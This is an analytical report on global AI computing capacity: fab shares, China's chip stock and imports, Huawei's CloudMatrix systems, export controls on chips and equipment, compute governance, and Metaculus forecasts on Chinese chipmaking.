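The United Arab Emirates has almost no advanced fabs but plans very large clusters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists 5 GW of announced capacity there. xAI's Colossus, the world's leading cluster in March 2025, needed about 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kW per chip. At that rate, 5 GW would run 3.3 million similar chips, almost four times the American total in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. Like planned fabs, these data centres may be delayed or never built. But Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the UAE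 and the United States as the most competitive countries for data centres, using a model that gives the most weight to how quickly one can start operating. The UAE depends on foreign chips, and its AI partnership with the United States, described in CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, gives the American government influence over how large the clusters become.

### Yearly supply and installed stock

Fab capacity is a rate, in wafers a month, while a country's computing power is a stock that builds up over several years. A country's share of the stock changes with its share of new supply:

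Share at year-end = share at start ÷ g + share of the year's supply × (1 − 1 ÷ g)

Here g is the factor by which the world's stock grows in a year, and the formula ignores chips that go out of use. Stanford HAI estimates that the stock has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, 70% of the stock at the end of a year is less than a year old. A country that started with 12% of the stock and received 5% of the new supply would fall to 7.1% within a year. An early lead therefore shrinks quickly unless the country keeps receiving a large share of new chips. Nvidia's estimated 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents is larger than the whole stock in Stanford HAI's estimate.

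The American share of new supply has been rising. According to Banyan Hill, it was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

Estimates of China's stock vary widely, partly because some include computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source | Date | H100-equivalents | Rented computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | end of 2025 | about 2 million | not included |
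| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 2.8 million | included |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 4.6 million | 1 million included |

The first figure follows from Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That would give China about 12% of the world's stock. But Epoch AI's range for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that uncertainty alone would put China's share between 9% and 17%. Trade data also suggest substantial smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

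The 2.8 million figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles that reached nearly the same number, one by counting supply and the other by estimating what Chinese AI models need. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the demand estimate starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that China uses only 20% of its fleet at any time. If it used 40%, the total would be 1.4 million. ChinaTalk claims only that the figure is correct to within an order of magnitude.

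The highest estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The Russian trade site ServerNews reports that the institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with rented foreign computing power growing from 1 million to 2.8 million. The estimates of 2.8 million in April and 4.6 million in October use different methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

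### A forecast of China's chip purchases in 2026

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% to be legally imported Nvidia H200s, an older chip than the B300, and about 25% to be Huawei Ascends made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign fabs illegally made for Chinese companies. He left out rented computing power.

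Epoch AI's unit accounts for both a chip's speed and the number of bits in each calculation. By that measure, a B300 equals about 3.4 H100s, so the forecast comes to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It would be closer to 0.8 million if the unit measured only 8-bit speed.

The H200s didn't arrive as expected, at least early in the year. ServerNews reports that since January 2026 the American government has considered licence applications for the H200, provided that the chips are tested independently in the United States and exporters show that the sales don't disadvantage American buyers. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had nevertheless fallen to zero by spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) describes H200 shipments as stalled in "regulatory limbo" while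 the Chinese government promoted domestic hardware.

If China received no H200s and the rest of Grunewald's forecast held, it would acquire only 128,000 B300-equivalents, which is below his interval. But domestic production now looks much larger than the 80,000 B300-equivalents he expected (25% of his total). Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output converts to about 260,000, and adding the 48,000 he expected from smuggling and illegal foreign production gives about 310,000. The total could be close to his forecast even without H200s, its largest component, and any delivered later in the year would add to it.

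### How much one developer can gather

A national total is a poor guide to the largest model a country can train, because the chips belong to many companies and most are busy with other work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images of cooling equipment, that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. That is less than 2% of the Institute for Progress's total for China and 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which therefore has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

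Horinger could still train a large model. Grunewald calculates that 320,000 B300-equivalents could train about six models on the scale of xAI's Grok 4 at once, which is about 53,000 for each model. Horinger has about 24,000, so training one such model there would take a little more than twice as long, if the chips worked as efficiently.

Developers can train a leading model without the world's largest cluster. Pilz and colleagues find that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. This comparison leaves out the chips that developers need for experiments before a final run and for serving users. ChinaTalk estimates that a dedicated cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the total stock, would cover China's training and research. Even in the United States, much of the computing power is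 unavailable to the leading developers, since Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's supply probably doesn't go to them.

A Chinese developer's largest cluster may be outside China. Grunewald cites SemiAnalysis's finding that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. He expected the two companies' largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026, about ten times the size of Horinger. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's AI computing power by more than 60%. Both a fab share and an estimate of China's computing power by location would miss all of this foreign capacity.

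### Power, capital and software

Pilz and colleagues report that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. If the trend continues, the largest system in 2030 will use two million chips and 9 GW, about as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main constraint on growth, and suggest that companies may respond by spreading a training run across several sites.

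China is better placed than the United States to power training clusters. University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) puts China's generating capacity at about 3,400 GW, two and a half times the American total, after growing by 370 GW in 2024. It cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be 47 GW short of power by 2028. Most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their rated maximum. Still, a million H100-equivalents at Horinger's 2.1 kW each would need only about 2 GW.

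The price of electricity matters less than how soon it is available. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, so a company should be willing to pay at least twice American power prices to open a year earlier. Building quickly is hard everywhere. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building with AI chips was operating by June 2025.

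American companies have far more money to spend than Chinese ones. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections of about $764 billion in capital spending by five large American technology companies in 2026, compared with $102 billion by four Chinese ones. The ratio of 7.5 is close to the ratio between the two countries' shares of computing power supplied since 2022. But a lack of money probably isn't limiting Chinese clusters at present. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, installing everything Huawei makes in 2026 would cost $70 billion, which the four Chinese companies could afford from their planned spending.

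Software determines how much of a cluster's theoretical speed its users get. Epoch AI finds that changing only the program that serves an AI model can alter performance by more than a factor of ten on the same chips. Huawei's software, CANN, makes its Ascend chips difficult to work with. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a more recent claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is accurate, Chinese developers can now train at least some large models without Nvidia.

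### CloudMatrix 384 and the use of many weaker chips

With the CloudMatrix 384, Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The system joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks with very fast links, so they can work together on one task. The closest Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 chips in a single rack. In the table, Nvidia's speed figure comes from its own specifications, the link speeds from Epoch AI, and the other Huawei figures from Tom's Hardware.

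| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit (quadrillion operations a second) | about 300 | about 180 | 1.7 |
| Link speed per chip | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.4 |
| Power | | | nearly 4 |

Huawei's 384-chip system is faster in total than Nvidia's 72-chip rack, but it uses more than twice as much energy per calculation. A country with plenty of electricity can tolerate this. Connecting more chips also gives Huawei an advantage, because all 384 can exchange data at 0.4 TB/s, while Nvidia's speed per chip drops to 0.1 TB/s when data leave the rack. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems and networking.

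The approach becomes harder with more chips. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 of them. It can't connect every pair at full speed, so Huawei arranges the chips in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Data travelling between distant chips pass through shared links, which can become congested. Performance then depends on whether the software can place tasks that exchange a lot of data on nearby chips, which is easier for some workloads than others. Many recent AI models consist of separate "experts", only a few of which process each piece of text, and spreading the experts over many chips gives each chip less to store and compute.

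More chips also mean more failures. Matching the peak 4-bit speed of one B300 takes 6.75 Ascend 950s. If each chip fails once every 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 100,000 B300s would have two failures an hour, while a cluster of 675,000 Ascends with the same peak speed would have more than 13. The additional cables, switches and optical parts can fail too, and a failure can force a training run back to its last saved state.

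The cost of this substitution depends heavily on the price of the chips. Epoch AI assumed $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory. At that price, a B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some tasks. By September 2026, Huawei was quoting about $37,000. At that price, the B300 provides more than six times as much arithmetic per dollar and almost twice as much memory bandwidth.

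Getting the same performance from weaker chips does not always cost much more. The Institute for Progress estimates that a training cluster of B30As, a less powerful Nvidia chip proposed for sale to China, would cost only about 20% more than a cluster of B300s with the same total performance. The B30A has the same underlying technology as the B300, so buyers lose little by using a larger number of B30As. Ascend chips have a less efficient manufacturing process and less mature software, and connecting more of them doesn't fix either problem.

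Even if CloudMatrix worked perfectly, Huawei would have to make enough chips to fill it. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take about 45 million Ascend 950s, 30 times as many Ascends as Huawei is likely to produce that year. ServerNews reports that Huawei has put more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs, its commercial version of CloudMatrix, into operation. If each has 384 chips, together they provide about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of Colossus 2. The strategy can give a few Chinese developers powerful clusters, but it can't offset a national chip shortage, because it uses up chips faster.

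### Willingness to pay, export controls and war

Some critics of chip policy argue that the location of fabs has little effect on who gets computing power, because the companies that expect to earn the most from chips will outbid the others. Suppose China made every AI chip and had electricity at half the American price. If OpenAI would pay twice as much for computing power as Chinese companies, suppliers would still have a strong reason to build data centres for OpenAI. Those data centres could be in almost any country, since few uses of AI require them to be close to the customer. On this view, export controls act like a tax. They raise the price in the restricted country, but smuggling and foreign cloud services continue as long as they are profitable.

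The figures for the United States fit this argument well. Its share of computing power is three times its share of advanced logic capacity, and its companies spend far more than their rivals. Competition between buyers also matters more when supply is short. CNAS (2026) finds that TSMC's capacity limits the supply of AI chips, so an extra order from one company tends to delay another's.

China's share is harder to explain by willingness to pay, because Chinese companies would buy many more American chips if both governments let them. The Institute for Progress estimates that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7, depending on Chinese demand and the number format used for the comparison. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's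 AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Smuggling has supplied much less, 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate.

Comparing controls to a tax also assumes that buyers can always find a seller at some price. Making an advanced chip requires equipment and knowledge that only a few companies have, so high prices in China don't quickly bring new producers into the market. Developers can get around the controls by renting chips through cloud services, but a government can restrict those services too, and a developer that rents its cluster can lose access suddenly. The Chinese government also steers companies towards domestic chips, even when they would prefer Nvidia's.

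If a war closed Taiwan's fabs, a country could lose its supply of new chips altogether. Even the richest buyers would have to compete for existing chips and the small output of fabs elsewhere. Existing clusters could keep running, but at the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, a country cut off for a year would end it with only 30% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain as the United States. Clusters in the Gulf are also exposed to a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis there probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion of AI computing, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

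## Uses in compute governance

Compute governance means using control over computing power to influence how people develop and use AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI because chips are physical objects whose owners can refuse to let others use them, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset almost for free. Governments could require cloud companies to report large training runs, keep a register of AI chips, steer chips towards some users with subsidies or export controls, or limit how many chips a cluster can connect. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these policies would be desirable and warn that bad ones could threaten privacy or concentrate power.

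Most compute governance policies work only if the governments behind them have influence over chipmakers, and people use fab shares to argue about how much they have. The shares appear in arguments for export controls, in claims that AI chips can be controlled because few producers make them, and in forecasts of when that might change.

### Export controls on chipmaking equipment

In 2020, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands required licences to export lithography machines that can print at 45 nm and below, but usually granted them. Khan and Flynn wanted the three countries to refuse licences for China and to extend the policy to other chipmaking equipment. They estimated what would happen if Chinese firms lost all their capacity at those nodes.

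| Chinese-owned fabs | Before | After | Points lost | Part of China's capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share | 15.2% | 10.6% | 4.6 | 30% |
| Quality-adjusted share | 3.0% | 0.2% | 2.8 | 93% |

Wafers at 45 nm or below made up less than a third of China's total but accounted for more than nine-tenths of its weighted capacity. On average, each counted about 30 times as much as a wafer made on an older process.

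Both rows describe the same policy, so quoting only one gives a partial picture. The fall from 3.0% to 0.2% fairly summarizes the effect on advanced computing. But fabs also use nodes between 22 and 45 nm to make microcontrollers and many other everyday chips. Measured by raw share, the policy would close 30% of Chinese-owned capacity, including much that has nothing to do with AI.

#### Assumptions in the scenario

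The published figures imply that the world's total capacity stays the same. China's raw share by location falls 4.6 points, from 22.6% to 18.0%. If nobody replaced the lost capacity, the world total would shrink and China's share by location would be about 18.9%. Khan and Flynn assume that other countries replace everything China loses, because demand for chips doesn't depend on where companies make them. That is reasonable in the long run, but new fabs take years to build, so there could be shortages in the meantime.

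The scenario also requires broad cooperation. Companies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90% of the equipment market, but Khan and Flynn list several types of machine that other countries could supply. For example, Germany makes electron-beam lithography machines, South Korea makes polishing and etching equipment, and Taiwan makes ion implanters. A single country that kept selling could weaken the controls on the machines it makes.

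Chinese toolmakers would have to be unable to fill the gap. In 2020 they produced about 2% of the world's chipmaking equipment and offered only a few of the dozens of types a fab needs.

Finally, the machines China had already imported would have to wear out. Khan and Flynn assume that Chinese companies couldn't maintain them without foreign service staff. They take the large market for refurbished equipment as a sign that repairs are difficult and expensive, but it also suggests that old machines can stay in use for a long time.

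#### The controls that governments adopted

The American rules of October 2022 were narrower than this proposal. For logic fabs, the equipment restrictions began at 16/14 nm instead of 45 nm. In Khan and Flynn's data, capacity at 16 nm and below accounted for at most 0.9 points of China's 3.0%, so a limit there would have threatened less than a third of the weighted capacity that their scenario removes. Separate limits for memory would have threatened additional capacity. Japan and the Netherlands later added their own restrictions, but Patel and colleagues argue that gaps between the three countries' rules let Chinese firms keep buying equipment.

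Khan and Flynn advised governments to keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial use, because a shortage would create customers for Chinese fabs. They thought restricting chips might be unwise until equipment controls had limited what those fabs could make. The American government instead restricted chips and equipment at the same time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes rules on AI chips above certain performance thresholds and accompanying restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

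China's raw share, counted by location, rose from 16.8% in May 2019 to 25.8% in the third quarter of 2023, according to the Federal Reserve, whereas it fell in the scenario. This doesn't refute Khan and Flynn, because no government adopted their full policy and the rules did not restrict most older nodes. They also expected China's share to keep rising without controls, as it had from 8% in 2007 to 15% in 2019. The effect of controls should therefore be measured against the share China would have had without them, which nobody can observe, rather than against its earlier share.

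Some people regard SMIC's 7 nm chips as proof that export controls failed, because SMIC made them without EUV. Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* reports that SMIC began making them in 2023, five years after TSMC introduced its own 7 nm process. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* judged that SMIC's process had true 7 nm density and good yields, although SemiAnalysis called the yields poor in 2025.

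Khan and Flynn predicted that the Dutch ban on EUV sales would stop Chinese fabs from advancing beyond 7 nm for the foreseeable future, and they noted that immersion DUV machines could reach 7 nm. They also warned in 2020 that the wording of existing rules didn't cover the more advanced immersion machines. Six years later, the prediction has held up, since SMIC's newest process is denser than its earlier ones but still in the 7 nm class. Their larger claim, that China couldn't maintain advanced fabs without foreign equipment, remains untested because SMIC still has it.

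#### Whether controls speed up Chinese toolmaking

Critics argue that export controls push China to build the machines it can no longer buy. An American Affairs article says "the era of Chinese ascendancy" in chipmaking equipment has arrived, driven by a network of companies around Huawei and by the country's established toolmakers. The article predicts that new Chinese fabs will be able to run on 50% domestic equipment by 2028. TrendForce cites a Reuters report that Huali, Hua Hong's contract manufacturing arm, has been developing its 7 nm process with help from domestic suppliers, including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival country's innovation, while very lenient ones are easy to get around.

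One reply is that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The government published a plan for the industry in 2014 and the broader Made in China 2025 programme in 2015, and Khan and Flynn report that it intended to spend $150 billion over ten years. But its early spending partly supports the critics. Of the first $12.7 billion from one state fund, 65% went to fabs, which used foreign machines, and only 8% went to equipment and materials.

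Export controls probably helped Chinese toolmakers by giving them customers. A fab that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to risk its yield on an untested domestic one. Khan and Flynn use the same reasoning to advise against restricting chip exports, but they don't apply it to equipment because they think that technology is too hard to replace.

Even if controls speed up China's toolmaking, they can still reduce its chipmaking capacity for many years. Suppose that with free imports China would add capacity for 10,000 advanced wafers a month each year. With controls, it adds 4,000 a year for five years, and then better domestic machines let it add 14,000 a year. After five years, its capacity is 30,000 wafers a month lower than it would have been with free imports, and it doesn't catch up until halfway through the thirteenth year. If the domestic machines let it add only 10,000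 a year, it never catches up. Whether the policy backfires depends on how good the domestic machines become and how much the intervening years matter. People who expect AI to become very powerful within a few years will care most about the early gap.

The forecast of 50% domestic equipment also calls for caution, because a fab that gets half its equipment from domestic suppliers may still depend on foreign ones for machines it can't run without. Lithography machines are the hardest to replace. In June 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave only a 37% chance that a fab would use a Chinese immersion lithography machine at scale by 2026 (*Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV...*).

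### Concentrated production as a point of control

Sastry and colleagues write that AI computing power is easy to detect, to measure and to withhold from particular users, partly because the supply chain for chips at 7 nm and below is concentrated. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the foundry market at 10 nm and below, and Samsung had the rest. These figures exclude Intel because they cover only foundries.

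Some of these properties depend more than others on chip production being concentrated. A large training cluster needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it would be fairly easy to detect even if dozens of companies made the chips. Measuring the world's supply is easier with few producers, because inspectors can count chips where they are made. If there were many producers, customs records and satellite images would still help. Withholding chips depends most on concentration, because a restricted buyer needs only one willing seller with enough chips.

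#### Measuring concentration at each step

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares concentration across the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to assess mergers:

HHI = 10,000 × Σs²

Here s is each participant's share of the market. The index is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and 1,000 when ten firms have equal shares. American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. The last column shows 10,000 divided by the index, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value.

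| Market | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV machines | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The premise is about fabs, but Akimitsu has no index for them and instead gives Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic production as 92%. Akimitsu presents this as a 2025 figure, but it comes from the 2021 report by Khan and colleagues. The estimates for 2022 and 2023 discussed earlier range from 52% to 69%, depending on the cut-off. A policy argument that used 92% as a current figure would greatly overstate Taiwan's share of advanced production.

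Akimitsu argues that a high index at these steps indicates a real bottleneck because users have no substitute. This is true of EUV for the most advanced nodes, but at 7 nm SMIC uses repeated DUV steps instead. Sastry and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that substitutes for EUV might produce advanced chips with a significant loss of efficiency. So an index of 10,000 for EUV machines overstates how much control ASML's home government has over 7 nm chips.

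Akimitsu also shows why control over an input works mainly through refusing to supply it, rather than raising its price. A small rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by the same percentage multiplied by the input's share of the total cost. The wafer is a small part of an AI chip's price. At $17,000 for a 5 nm wafer that holds enough dies for 30 two-die chips, the silicon costs about $570 per chip if every die works and about $1,100 if half of them fail. A B300 sells for roughly $40,000, so doubling the wafer price would add less than 3%. But if TSMC refused to make the wafers, Nvidia would have no B300s to sell.

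#### Country shares and firm shares

Concentration by country can fall while concentration by firm hardly changes. TrendForce's location shares for advanced foundry capacity in 2023 (68% in Taiwan, 12% in the United States, 11% in South Korea and 8% in China) give a concentration index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, of about 4,950. Its latest forecast for 2030 puts 55% in Taiwan and 28% in the United States, which would lower the index to between 3,800 and 4,100, depending on how the remaining 17% is divided. But much of the new American capacity will belong to TSMC, so a government that wanted changes to all advanced chips would still have to deal with mostly the same companies.

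AI developers show the opposite pattern. In Akimitsu's data, the index for organisations that release leading models stays near 500. But the index for their home countries rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, as releases became concentrated in the United States and China. The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released by July.

The choice between the two measures depends on the policy. For a rule that requires chips to contain monitoring hardware, the most relevant shares are those of chip designers and foundries, and of the countries whose laws bind them. The American government can set rules for Nvidia no matter where TSMC makes the wafers. The location of fabs matters more for inspecting them or planning for a war over Taiwan.

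Neither measure is enough for a policy of withholding chips, which depends on how much capacity lies outside the agreement. Suppose one cooperating firm makes 90% of advanced chips and an independent one makes 10%. The index is 8,200, but a restricted buyer can still buy from the independent firm. If three equal firms make all the chips and all three cooperate, the index is only 3,333, yet the market is easier to control because a restricted buyer has no independent supplier.

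China's share of capacity at 7 nm and below was about 2% to 5% around the start of 2026. Even a share this small can be enough for one large project. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 takes about 180,000 by Grunewald's figures, so Huawei's output would be enough to train four or five of them at once if developers could gather all the chips and use them efficiently. Some of those chips rely on foreign memory, so the number would be lower if China relied only on domestic supplies. Export controls can still limit how many people in China use AI and how many models its companies train, but China's low share doesn't show that the controls can prevent a single determined developer from training a large model.

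#### How long the concentration might last

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of the supply chain could change, and they list countries' incentive to build separate supply chains among the limits of compute governance. Ansari develops this into a warning about timing. One proposed tool is a meter inside the chip that counts its calculations and would let inspectors verify a treaty on AI training. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such tools, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the world's chips to include them. Work started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, would therefore finish between late 2031 and spring 2034.

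In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, new Chinese fabs and better methods for training across distant sites erode the leverage of today's producers by about 2032. Only the fastest version of the timetable would meet that date. The fab figures suggest that Chinese capacity alone would take longer to have this effect. Even if China reached its target of 100,000 wafers a month in 2027 or 2028, it would have only 7% to 8% of the world's capacity at 7 nm and below. But as the Huawei example shows, a country can have enough chips for a few large training runs long before it has a large share of the market. With training methods that need less computing power, it would have enough even sooner.

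### Forecasts of Chinese chipmaking

If control over chips depends on a gap in manufacturing, governments need to know when the gap is closing. Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023) is a forecasting tournament on this subject. Participants give probabilities, and the site combines them into a community forecast. The tournament opened in December 2023 to support research at IAPS, where Grunewald wrote the questions, and runs until January 2033. A second round followed in January 2024, and by October 2024 Metaculus listed 27 questions.

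Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab achieve a process with a density of greater than 150M...* (2023) is a forecasting question about whether a Chinese fab will have a process with more than 150 million transistors per square millimetre by 2027. A quality-adjusted share uses the same measure, transistor density, as its weight. The table compares the forecasts with those for two related questions.

| Date | Density above 150 MTr/mm² by 2027 | A Chinese foundry with at least 20% of the market before 2033 | EUV in volume production at a Chinese fab before 2033 |
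|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 70% | 55% | 80% |
| July 2025 | 75% | – | – |
| August 2025 | 79% | – | – |
| October 2025 | – | 70% | – |
| November 2025 | 79% | – | – |
| June 2026 | 21% | 53% | 87% |

The density forecast fell from 79% to 21% in about seven months, most likely because time was running out. SMIC's N+3 process has about 113 MTr/mm², and the company would need a process 32% denser before the question closes on 1 January 2027. Even TSMC's basic 5 nm process, at about 138 MTr/mm², would fall short. The number of forecasters also rose from 29 to 44, so new participants may account for part of the drop.

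Forecasters don't seem to have become more pessimistic about China in the long run. The EUV forecast rose over the same period, and in June 2026 they gave an 85% chance of a Chinese process at 5 nm or below by 2030, and 75% for 3 nm or below. They appear to have changed their view of when China will advance much more than their view of whether it will. Anyone using a single forecast as a warning sign should therefore also look at questions with later deadlines.

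#### What the density threshold can miss

Density is a better threshold than a node name or any single dimension on the chip. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the closest wires in SMIC's N+3 process are 32.5 nm apart, compared with about 36 nm in many high-performance circuits of a recent Intel processor. The article concludes that the closer spacing doesn't make SMIC's process competitive with Intel's or with TSMC's newest ones.

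Stacking could also make density misleading. In May 2026, Huawei announced a design method called LogicFolding, and Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that phone chips due in the autumn would be the first to use it. Epoch AI explains that the method stacks logic circuits vertically to fit more transistors into the same area, although Huawei remains limited to 5 to 7 nm-class processes. Two layers at 113 MTr/mm² would give the finished chip 227 MTr/mm², well above the threshold, without any improvement in the process.

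Whether that would count depends on the question's rules. The forecast was still 21% in early June, less than two weeks after the announcement, so most forecasters either didn't expect it to count or didn't expect it in time. The effect on a national share is clearer. If Huawei stacks layers from separate wafers, each wafer still carries the same number of transistors, so the fab's weighted capacity doesn't change. An early-warning threshold should therefore use density per layer.

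Crossing the threshold would also change China's position less than the attention to it suggests. If SMIC has capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, China's weighted share of capacity at 7 nm and below is about 3.4%, on the assumptions used earlier. Raising the density of all these wafers from 113 to 150 MTr/mm² would lift that share to about 4.4%, while doubling the number of wafers at the old density would lift it to about 6.5%. A single test line could also cross the threshold without producing many chips. So a government that wants early warning should track wafer volume, yield and HBM supply as well as density.

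#### Market share as a warning sign

The question about a 20% market share measures one company's revenue, so it could easily mislead someone looking for a forecast of national capacity. According to Manifold's *Will any Chinese semiconductor foundry have 20% or more global semiconductor market...*, a copy on another forecasting site, the question resolves as yes if one Chinese foundry has at least 20% of world foundry revenue in any quarter before 2033. China already had more than 26% of world foundry capacity in 2025, but SMIC had less than 6% of revenue.

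To reach 20% by the end of 2032, SMIC would have to increase its market share by about 20% every year, after four years of little change. A merger, or a loss of production in Taiwan, could raise its share that far much sooner. Even so, the 53% probability on Metaculus in June 2026 looks high. Only 68 people had made a forecast, and some may have been thinking of China's share of capacity, which is much larger.

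### A checklist for quoted shares

A share can be correct without supporting the argument it is used in. Liang and Li's title, *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*, contains a typical example. The table lists questions to ask about any such figure and applies them to the 31% figure.

| Question | Applied to the 31% |
|---|---|
| Which fabs and chips does it cover? | Foundries at 28 nm. Memory, most chips that companies make for themselves and leading AI processors are outside it. |
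| Does it count by owner or by location? | The title leaves this open. UMC's 28 nm fab in China belongs in a location share but not in a share for Chinese firms. |
| Is the capacity already in production? | Not all of it, since the figure is a forecast for 2027. |
| How does it treat fabs with several nodes? | Counting a whole site at 28 nm would overstate the share if older lines run there too. |
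| How much does the result depend on the weights? | Very little, because every wafer is at the same node. |
| What is it compared with? | To show growth, an earlier share needs the same coverage. To show the effect of export controls, the comparison must be with an estimate of China's share without them. |
| Is this capacity what limits the outcome? | It may be for car and appliance chips. For AI chips, 7 nm wafers, HBM and packaging matter more. |
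| Would the conclusion survive a plausible error? | A claim that China will be a major supplier would survive an error of five points. A claim that it will pass 30% would not. |
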